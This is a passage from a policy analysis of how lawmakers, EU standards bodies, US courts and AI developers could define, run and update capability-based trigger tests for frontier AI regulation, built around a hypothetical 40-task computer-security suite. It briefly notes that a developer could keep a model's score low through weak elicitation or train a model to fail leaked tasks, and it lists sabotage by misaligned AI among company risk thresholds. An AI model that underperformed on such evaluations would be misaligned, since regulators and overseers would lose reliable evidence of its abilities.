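Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte is still talking to her but hasn't formally joined it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026). The revised bill competes with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, announced as an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), is now a discussion draft.

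All three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers to do the testing, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. SAFE would also require models to meet safety standards set by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably leave developers the most discretion.

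SAFE would move furthest towards tests written by a regulator, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The tests could be out of date before anyone used them, unless the regulator kept revising them. Demand for outside testers may grow sooner, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

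### A definition written by CAISI

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct CAISI, which already tests AI for the government, to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks that worry lawmakers. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI.

The proposal would give the work to people who already test leading models, and it fits the advice in *Legal Considerations* to let an agency write the detailed criteria. Under a capability definition, the 6 × 10^25 model that solves 30 of the 40 tasks would be subject to the same duties as a larger model with the same skills, while a large model that solved only five might be subject to none.

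Because CAISI's testing is voluntary, Congress would also have to say which companies must submit a model. A compute or spending threshold could do that if it were low enough to include efficient models. Maldonado doesn't say whether CAISI or the developer would run the test, and a developer that ran it could keep its model's score low through weak elicitation.

The definition is also meant to serve two aims that can conflict. Maldonado wants it to follow dangerous capabilities and to keep the category relatively small, and cites the EU's comparison with the most advanced models as an example. These aims are compatible while only a few models are dangerous. If 200 models could carry out a serious intrusion by 2030, a definition based on danger would cover all of them, while one based on the technological frontier would cover the best few and exempt the rest, even though they had the same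 abilities that led Congress to regulate.

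## The record of standards bodies

In Europe, standards bodies usually write the technical detail of product safety law, so they are obvious candidates to write the capability test that the AI Act lacks. So far they have produced one standard with legal effect under the Act, more than three years after the Commission first asked for it. It covers quality management at companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or policing, and contains no capability test.

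### How a standard takes legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request that names the legal requirements to cover. The standards bodies can refuse it.
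2. For AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21 drafts the text.
3. The draft goes out for public comment, a stage known as the enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC's members then normally vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and the request.
5. If the standard is good enough, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where EU laws appear.

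A company that follows the standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the company is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that the company does not. The Parliament or a member state can still object to the standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission can reject a standard but can't rewrite its technical content. As a fallback, it can issue its own technical rules, called *common specifications*. In February it had no plans to do so, but it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

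A presumption of conformity fits compliance tests better than trigger tests because it concerns whether a company has met a duty, not whether the duty exists. A standard could become part of a trigger test only if another legal act referred to it. The Commission could include such a reference in a delegated act under Article 51, for example by counting only scores obtained with a particular standard method.

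The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The result of a single run of the invented 40-task suite would probably not be reproducible for any model near the threshold.

### Who writes the standards and who pays

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups also follow the work. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

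Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint prompted the Ombudsman's inquiry, says a few large companies dominate the process. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts, according to the committee's 2025 questionnaire. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the Commission has no official figures and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. Even if those groups make up most of the experts, they may contribute less than half of the working hours.

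The EU funds some of the smaller participants. Its average yearly grants are €1.65 million for the small-business group, €1.37 million for the consumer group, €833,000 for the environmental group and €366,000 for the trade unions, but these cover all standards, not just AI. A fellowship programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. That is roughly €8,000 each, far too little to match a company that pays an employee to attend full-time. CEN-CENELEC also gets EU grants for the AI work, and its national members sell the finished standards.

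Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because this would exclude AI companies and their expertise. The refusal is reasonable for a standard on quality management. If the committee were writing a trigger test, however, companies would be helping to set the criteria that determine whether the law applies to them.

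### One standard in three years

The European Commission first requested standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and by September 2024 the two bodies were reporting significant delays. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request in June 2025 to match the final Act. It covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after it was issued.

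The standards bodies missed their deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures intended to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and any draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the final vote. The committee would then deal with comments from that enquiry in the standard's next version, so a flawed version might take effect before the committee had dealt with a valid objection to it.

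CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first result, the quality management standard, in July. The Commission published its reference on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost three years and five months after the first request.

Other drafts are further behind. The cybersecurity draft reached its enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months late. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry from June, gives a planned publication date of January 2027. The logging draft reached its enquiry over 15 months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for 30 May 2027, three months after the Commission's request expires.

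These delays helped postpone most of the law's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Its preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards, the lack of common specifications and other guidance, and the late creation of national authorities.

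The postponement shows the risk of relying on a standards body to write a trigger test. The high-risk duties could legally have started without standards, because following a standard is voluntary, but the missing standards became a political reason to wait. The problem would be worse for a law whose trigger depended on a missing test, because nobody could say which models the law covered. Developers who expected to be covered would also have a reason to let the committee work slowly. The duties for general-purpose models avoided this problem because they rely on a compute figure, and the Code of Practice takes the place of standards.

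### Standards for general-purpose models

CEN-CENELEC has no standard for evaluating general-purpose models, and the Commission hadn't requested one by October 2026. The Act provides for such requests "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wants to try out the Code of Practice first, and that companies may have to wait until at least 2030 for standards. The 2026 amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, require the Commission to request more standards for AI in regulated products, which will probably add to CEN-CENELEC's workload.

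The standards being developed for high-risk systems won't incidentally fill the gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the quality management standard was never meant to cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, such as adversarial testing. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that work on robustness (how well a system copes with errors and unexpected inputs) dealt almost exclusively with neural networks as a single category and largely left out generative and general-purpose models.

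The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It describes how an organisation should plan, carry out, check and improve its management of AI. It requires an impact assessment but doesn't list the risks to assess, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out. A company could therefore follow it without finding out whether its model can break into a network. The European Commission decided that it wasn't suitable even for the Act's quality management duties, partly because it uses a different concept of risk.

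NIST's guidance on generative AI is more specific, naming twelve categories of risk, including information security and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* classes it with the management standards, because it concerns whether a company manages risks rather than what tests of its system reveal. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST and ISO/IEC guidance for developers of the most advanced models. It comes from researchers at Berkeley rather than a standards body, and it too consists of practices and controls. NIST's outline of a standard on testing is more relevant, but it describes a method, and someone must still supply the tasks.

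None of these documents contains a capability test with tasks and a score that triggers duties. Standards bodies could write one in principle. The Commission's 2025 request lets standards set specific accuracy measures for particular kinds of AI system where this is justified. The Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe has numerical pass marks, although it tests what a model refuses to say, not how capable it is.

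### Public access and secret tasks

In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (March 2024), the EU Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, so the Commission can't withhold them to protect the standards bodies' copyright and sales. The reasoning is hard to fault, since people should be able to read the law without buying it.

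If a harmonised standard contained the 40 computer-security tasks, the ruling would let anyone request them, including developers who wanted to train a model to fail. The tasks would probably have leaked long before then, because companies' experts sit on the committee and the enquiry is open to all interested parties.

CEN-CENELEC keeps its working documents from outsiders, and the Commission argues that the ruling doesn't apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She closed her inquiry on 25 November. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration by the Commission but suggests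 that it encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

A held-out test needs public debate about what to measure, but its questions must stay secret. The standards process is nearly the opposite, because companies can see the questions and outsiders can't follow the debate.

### Slow consensus and the developers who fill the gap

Schuett and colleagues doubted that standards bodies could keep up with the details of AI safety, and the record supports their doubt. If JTC 21 had chosen a benchmark in May 2023 that stayed useful only as long as SWE-bench Verified did, and had spent as long on it as it spent on quality management, the benchmark would have been useless for almost two years by the time it took legal effect.

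Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that the real problem is laws that leave their substance to unwritten technical specifications, not the speed of technology. Few people understand both the law and the engineering, standards bodies often lack money, and industry participants have reasons to keep the text vague. The quality management standard partly supports this view, since it took more than three years even though the subject doesn't change quickly. But whatever caused the delay, the tasks in a capability test would be out of date by the time the standard was published.

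Defenders of standards can reply that a standard can fix just the method, meaning how to run a test, count attempts, calculate errors and keep records, while a regulator or testing institute supplies the tasks and the threshold. Methods go out of date more slowly than tasks, and disclosing them does much less harm. The Commission's 2025 request already divides accuracy testing in a similar way. The standards must require companies to choose their own accuracy measures and levels, declare them and measure them reliably.

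The accuracy example also shows the weakness of the split, because the company supplies the other half. Just Security suggests asking whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. A standard that only requires a developer to choose a threshold and measure its model carefully fails that test.

Just Security argues that when standards are missing, companies' own documents gradually define what the law means. If an agency uses AI to detect benefit fraud and no standard says how many false accusations are acceptable, a court may have only the agency's own documents to judge it by. The article cites the Dutch tax authority, whose risk-scoring algorithm helped it wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of fraud. There was no published error limit that could have forced an earlier correction.

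This predicts how courts will behave, and the article doesn't cite an AI Act case that has gone that way. The postponement also weakens the prediction for high-risk systems, whose makers need not show compliance until at least December 2027. It is more convincing for general-purpose models, since their developers already have duties and choose their own risk tiers under the Code. Just Security acknowledges that companies take a risk too, because a court or regulator may later reject what they wrote.

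### What a standard could fix for five years

If the Commission requested a method standard today and the committee worked at its previous pace, the standard would take legal effect in spring 2030. To last five years, it would have to suit the models of 2035. The table shows which parts of the 40-task test might still be usable then.

| Part of the test | Could a standard fix it? | What it could require |
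|---|---|---|
| Records | Yes | A note of the versions of the model, tasks and software, and whether refusals were on |
| Practice tasks | Yes | Separate tasks for tuning prompts, so that all 40 can count |
| Statistical error | Yes | A formula for the margin of error and a minimum number of repeat runs |
| Attempts | Partly | A way to count attempts and feedback, with the number left to whoever sets the threshold |
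| Broken or leaked tasks | Partly | A procedure for removing them and adjusting the score, but no list of tasks |
| Token cap | Only as a rule | Scores at several caps, and a statement of whether they were still rising |
| Prompts, tools and agent program | No | At most, evidence that the testers tried the best ones available |
| The 40 tasks | No | A description of the skills they must cover |
| The 50% threshold | No | Nothing, because it depends on the tasks and on how much risk is acceptable |

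Even a standard this limited would prevent some errors. For example, it could require five runs of all 40 tasks, so that fewer models cross the threshold by luck.

The token cap is the hardest part to turn into a lasting rule. A standard could require testers to raise the cap until the score stops rising, but the UK institute's study found no plateau on hacking tasks, so a tester following that rule might run out of money before the score levelled off.

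A harmonised standard, unlike ordinary guidance, could also protect developers that use outdated tests. If better ways of eliciting hacking skills appeared in 2032, a developer that followed the standard's 2030 method could still claim the presumption of conformity for its compliance tests, and the AI Office would have to prove that the testing was inadequate. The Commission's current request makes this more likely by defining the state of the art as what the field accepts as good practice. That may not include the latest research, which attackers are free to use. The standard would therefore need to present its method as a minimum and require developers to use stronger elicitation when it becomes available.

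The tasks and the threshold would still need to be set out somewhere with legal effect. A standard could refer to a task set that the AI Office keeps secret and replaces every year, but the current request calls for clear and specific references, and such a task set would be awkward to reference that way. Putting the reference in a delegated act would be simpler. The act could set the threshold at 50%, have the AI Office maintain the 40 tasks, and require testers to follow the standard when they run them.

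## US court rulings on who may define and change a legal test

No US frontier-AI statute makes its duties depend on a capability test, so courts have not ruled on one. If Congress adopted the hypothetical suite of 40 computer-security tasks, a developer whose model solved 20 of them would have good reason to sue. Judges would turn to doctrines from disputes over phone subsidies, coal prices and power plants, which allow Congress to let an agency write and revise the test. But the agency could lose its case if the statute left out a few words.

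### Giving the test to an agency

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the *nondelegation doctrine* forbids Congress from delegating it. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy to pursue and limits on the agency's authority. This requirement is easy to satisfy. The Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two decisions, both from 1935, and it has upheld an instruction to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

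In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the principle by six votes to three. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from phone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The challengers argued that a statute raising money needs a numerical cap. The majority disagreed, because "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum and the statute specifies which customers and services qualify. The challengers also objected that the FCC could redefine the subsidised services as technology advanced. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that a programme defined as providing a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago.

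Her reply would also help an agency that needs new test tasks every year or two. Congress could tell the agency to cover models that can carry out serious computer intrusions with little human help, and to revise the tests as models improve, without mentioning 40 tasks or 50%. Congress would have to give more guidance if a positive result could block a release than if it only triggered a report, because the Court expects clearer limits on greater powers.

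Some lawyers hope for a stricter rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions but may let agencies fill in the details. On that view, Congress would probably have to choose the level of danger, though an agency could still write the 40 tasks. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that none of the Court's precedents rules out a stricter decision later. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggests that the justices no longer need a stricter rule because they already limit agencies by refusing to defer to their readings of statutes and by demanding clear authority for major rules. A trigger test is more likely to fail on one of those two grounds.

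### Tests written by private bodies

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices to an agency, which could approve, reject or change them, and the Court upheld this arrangement in 1940. *Consumers' Research* followed the 1940 case because a private non-profit makes the financial projections for the phone subsidies but the FCC has the final say. How rarely the FCC changed the figures didn't matter, as long as they couldn't take effect without its consent.

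A standards body, or even a group of leading developers, could therefore draft the 40 tasks if an agency then adopted them. A statute that covered any model as soon as it tested positive with a licensed verifier would be easier to challenge in court, because the government would have approved the verifier and its methods in advance, but no official would have approved the decision to impose duties on a particular company. Congress could avoid this problem by having the verifier report a score and an official decide whether to designate the model. *Carter Coal* is a much weaker objection to developer frameworks, because a developer that writes a test only for its own models is not regulating its competitors.

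Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the 2025 decision but doubted that a separate doctrine against private delegation exists, because nothing in the Constitution's text appears to support one. No other justice joined her opinion, so a careful drafter would still give an official the final decision.

### Who decides what the statute means

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, the forty-year practice in which courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

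*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to 3 horsepower, while manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. A court upheld the department's definition in 2011 because the phrase was ambiguous and the definition was reasonable. Today a court would probably compare the two definitions and pick the better one, unless it found that Congress had left the choice to the department. A court would face much the same question in a dispute over whether solving 20 tasks amounts to "advanced cyber capability".

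A number written into a regulation can still be challenged in court. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve*, a federal appeals court refused to defer to the central bank's 21-cent cap on card fees, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group that campaigns for limits on agency power. The Supreme Court had ruled in the same dispute in 2024 that a company has six years to sue from the date a rule first harms it, even if the rule is much older, so a developer founded in 2035 could challenge a test adopted in 2027.

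The simplest protection is for the statute to say explicitly that the agency "shall define" the term. *Loper Bright* still allows this kind of delegation. Courts also still give agencies considerable leeway on facts and policy. The agency would probably win a dispute over whether the suite has become too easy if it explained its evidence, because that is a factual question. But a judge would decide independently whether "cyber capability" includes finding flaws for defensive purposes, since that depends on what the statute means.

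Justice Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would decide what rules constrain AI. *Legal Considerations* argues that she probably overstated the ruling's effect, since Congress can still explicitly delegate authority to agencies. The harder problem is that drafters can't foresee which words will matter. For example, a statute that lets an agency update a compute threshold may not let it replace that threshold with one based on the tasks a model solves.

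### Major questions

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) struck down a federal rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim power over a matter of great economic or political significance.

*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical in which a licensing law lets the Commerce Department define frontier models by "technical conditions". The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover powerful models that need little compute. A judge who dislikes regulation could hold that Congress never clearly approved the larger scheme. If the original statute had mentioned capability tests as an alternative to compute, anyone challenging the change would have a much weaker case.

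The major questions doctrine may be losing force. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The other three said that an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Ronald Levin, in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), expects the doctrine to matter less, partly because Justice Amy Coney Barrett now treats it as ordinary interpretation. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, in the California Law Review, suggests the Court might stop using it for a while. But it also reports that a federal trial court in Pennsylvania recently applied the doctrine to immigration detention, so a developer could still win with it in a lower court.

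A computer-security test has a further defence, because its purpose is partly national security. The three dissenters in the tariff case thought the majority had wrongly extended the major questions doctrine into foreign affairs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). The three justices who applied the doctrine refused to make an exception for foreign affairs, but they stressed that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to set peacetime tariffs. The Constitution has no similar clause about software. If the other justices kept to their positions, at most three might vote to use the doctrine against such a test. A court could still reject the test on an ordinary reading of the statute.

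### A specifier the president can dismiss

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down this protection at the Federal Trade Commission and overruled the 1935 precedent behind many such agencies. The law firm Steptoe's *The Supreme Court Kicks Humphrey’s to the Curb at End of Term* reports the ruling and notes that its effect on other agencies is still uncertain.

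A president who thought the 50% threshold too strict could probably now replace the commissioners who chose it. A public body that writes tests could therefore depend on the White House even if it took no money from the industry. But the ruling does remove one legal objection, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised in *Consumers' Research* when he suggested that courts might need stricter delegation rules for independent agencies because no elected official answers for their decisions.

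### Fair notice and penalties

The government can't punish a company for breaking a rule the company had no fair chance to know about. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside FCC decisions that applied a stricter policy on brief swearing and nudity to programmes that had aired before the FCC adopted it.

A developer could make the same complaint if an agency fined it for failing to report a model that solved 20 tasks, when nobody had said whether the model got one attempt per task or five. Held-out tests make this worse because the developer can't calculate its own score. The duty could instead begin when the agency tells the developer the result. That would delay the safeguards a little, so the agency would need to test models early.

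Fair notice doesn't stop an agency from changing its test for the future. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), e-cigarette companies complained that the FDA had demanded different scientific evidence from what it had said it wanted. The Court found the FDA's decisions consistent enough with its guidance, which had not committed it to particular kinds of study. When an agency changes position, it must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider companies that relied on the old policy. An agency that had promised to count only one attempt per task would have to justify a later change more fully than one that had promised "realistic" testing.

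In 2026 the Court also upheld the FCC's practice of assessing penalties in its own proceedings, reasoning that a company can seek a jury trial if the agency tries to enforce the penalty. The law firm MoloLamken counts this as a win for agencies. If an AI regulator assessed penalties the same way, a jury might have to decide whether a model that solved 20 tasks had solved the last one by luck.

### The First Amendment and pre-release controls

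A law that requires government approval before publication is a *prior restraint*, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claims of harm to national security. Developers could argue that releasing a model is also publication, and that the government therefore can't make them wait for a test result.

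The closest precedents concern encryption. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The comparison with model weights is imperfect because people write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights.

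After the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, Dean Ball called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes him as conceding that this won't be easy, "given the national security implications". In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, Ball was more doubtful that the First Amendment would block burdensome AI rules. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

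The government's best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of the video app affected speech, but upheld it because the government's concern was China's access to Americans' data, not the content of the videos. An agency could similarly argue that the 40-task suite measures whether a model can break into computers, regardless of the opinions the model expresses. A biological-weapons test is harder to defend this way because it scores the information in the model's answers.

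Whether a law survives a free speech challenge also depends on the duties that follow a positive result. Requiring a developer to guard its weights hardly affects speech, while requiring it to publish a risk assessment compels speech. Lawfare explains that courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, and such laws rarely survive. Rules on commercial speech face a milder test. *X.AI v. Bonta*, an early appellate case on AI disclosure, was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, according to the Open Markets Institute (2026), which supports California's side. The case concerns training data, but the court's reasoning could affect laws that make developers publish their thresholds.

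### Procedures and exceptions

A court can strike down a good test if the agency adopted it in the wrong way. Notice-and-comment rulemaking is slow, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Courts also expect an agency to disclose the technical data behind a proposed rule, a requirement that an appeals court set in 1973 in a case about cement plants. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a held-out test, whose tasks must stay secret. The agency could publish everything except the tasks in current use, but no court has decided whether that would be enough.

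The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, contains several exceptions:

- An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", for example in an emergency. Courts read this narrowly, and an agency that delayed for a year will struggle to claim urgency.
- Guidance needs no notice and comment if it only explains the law or announces how the agency plans to use its discretion. It can't create new binding duties.
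- Rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function are exempt. A test for protecting military networks might qualify, but a general test for commercial models might not, even if foreign hackers are one of the dangers.

A 2018 statute exempts most of the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from notice and comment and from court challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act. This helps explain how the department could put its 2023 chip rule into force so quickly. Companies can still bring constitutional claims and, in extreme cases, argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers. The statute does require public comment when the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" for control.

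The department could use a trigger test to decide which models need an export licence. Since exports include giving controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, such a rule could affect a company's own staff and customers. But the statute wouldn't support a general duty to audit models that only Americans have.

Agencies can also adopt a private standard by citing it in a regulation, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. The citation covers only the approved edition, so if the standards body publishes a new one, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation. Some US workplace-safety rules still cite editions from the 1960s. The standard must be reasonably available to the companies it affects, so an agency couldn't adopt a secret task list this way.

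### Replacing a saturated suite

Suppose every model released in the past year has solved at least 20 of the 40 tasks, and the agency wants to replace them with 40 harder tasks it has written. How long the replacement takes depends mostly on where the old tasks are written down.

| Where the suite is written | Steps | Likely time | Main risk in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes an amendment and the president signs it | Unpredictable, possibly years | Low, apart from First Amendment claims |
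| Regulation | Proposal, comments, replies, final rule and 30-day wait, plus White House review if the rule is significant | Perhaps a year | Moderate: weak explanation, undisclosed data, authority too narrow |
| Guidance under a broad statutory standard | The agency publishes the new suite | Days or weeks | High if officials treat a score of 20 as binding |
| Private standard cited in a regulation | The standards body publishes a new edition, then the agency amends its regulation | The body's time plus perhaps a year | Moderate, as for a regulation |
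| Export-control rule | The Commerce Department publishes a new rule | Days or weeks | Low on procedure; speech claims remain |

If the new suite stays useful for 18 months, as SWE-bench Verified did, a year of rulemaking would take up two-thirds of that time. The agency would have a good reason to skip the comment period if someone suddenly posted the old tasks online, but models usually outgrow a test gradually and visibly. The private route could be even slower. If the new edition took as long as Europe's quality management standard, it would arrive after almost three and a half years, and only then would the agency start its own year of work.

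An agency can issue guidance quickly because the statute supplies the binding rule, for instance that duties apply to any model able to carry out serious intrusions, and the score is only evidence that a model meets it. For each model, the agency would have to show that the statutory standard was met and consider any argument from the developer that the 20 solved tasks were unrealistic. It could manage this for a dozen leading developers but not for hundreds of models. Officials may be tempted to apply the duties automatically to any model that solves 20 tasks, and courts consider how officials use guidance as well as the disclaimer on its first page. In 2000 a federal appeals court set aside environmental guidance that in practice made state officials demand more emissions monitoring from companies.

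Harder tasks also change what the threshold means. Suppose the agency runs its older models on both suites and finds that a model that solved 20 of the old tasks solves only 8 of the new ones. If the threshold stays at 50%, models that solve between 8 and 19 new tasks escape duties that similar models used to have. If the agency lowers the threshold to 8, it still corresponds to the same level of danger, and every new model is still covered. Choosing between these is a policy decision. An agency with authority only to "update the tasks" would have a weak legal argument for using a harder suite to exempt half the industry.

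### Drafting a statute that would survive

Congress could reduce most of these risks by writing the following into the statute:

- the danger it wants to prevent, described in words, with the factors the agency must weigh
- explicit authority to define covered models by capability tests, compute or other evidence, and to replace one measure with another
- a split procedure, with notice and comment for the level of danger, the scoring rules and the skills tested, and an express exemption for replacing individual tasks
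- a government decision before any privately written test, or any verifier's finding, takes legal effect
- duties that begin a fixed number of days after the agency tells the developer its result
- quick court review of any order that delays a release
- a compute threshold that applies if a court strikes down the capability test

The split procedure would save the most time. Congress can exempt a decision from notice and comment, but only expressly. Developers could then comment once on the level of danger, and the agency could replace leaked or outdated tasks within weeks. To stay within its exemption, the agency would have to show that a new set of tasks was as hard as the old one, or adjust the threshold to compensate.

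Drafters still have to decide how much discretion to give an agency. *Legal Considerations* warns that narrow authority may be too rigid when the technology changes, while very broad authority gives unelected officials control over which models to regulate and invites challenges under the nondelegation and major questions doctrines. A statute could define the danger narrowly but give the agency broad authority over how to measure it. An agency told to find models that can carry out serious intrusions could then abandon the 40 tasks for a better test, but couldn't use its authority to regulate models that spread misinformation.

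## The record of developers' own capability thresholds

AI companies have written, run and judged trigger tests for their own models since 2023, longer than anyone else who specifies such tests. Several times they have tightened safeguards before any test proved a model dangerous. They have also repeatedly reworded their thresholds, and Anthropic, whose framework is the oldest, no longer fixes in advance which test will decide whether a model has crossed one.

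### Three companies, three sets of thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, alongside a new document on legal compliance.

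| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities named | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment, now one domain |
| Main evidence | A written risk report, with no fixed tests | Automated tests and closer study by experts | "Early-warning" tests, then an overall assessment |
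| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Google's own governance bodies |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds are fairly similar, and neither company sets a score. Anthropic's covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" level, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, covers models that give such novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays fixed as models improve, unlike the EU's, which is the most advanced models.

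The companies differ much more on computer security. OpenAI's High level covers a model that can automate either whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a model could solve all 40 tasks in the invented suite without crossing any of the policy's four thresholds. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

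Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they define it differently. Anthropic's is based on the company's pace of progress. OpenAI's High level applies if a model helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Google DeepMind has one level for automating research and another for accelerating it. Anthropic declared its threshold met in November 2026, while the forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both Google DeepMind levels as not reached. Because the definitions differ, these results don't establish whether AI is speeding up research more at Anthropic or at Google DeepMind.

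### From fixed tests to written arguments

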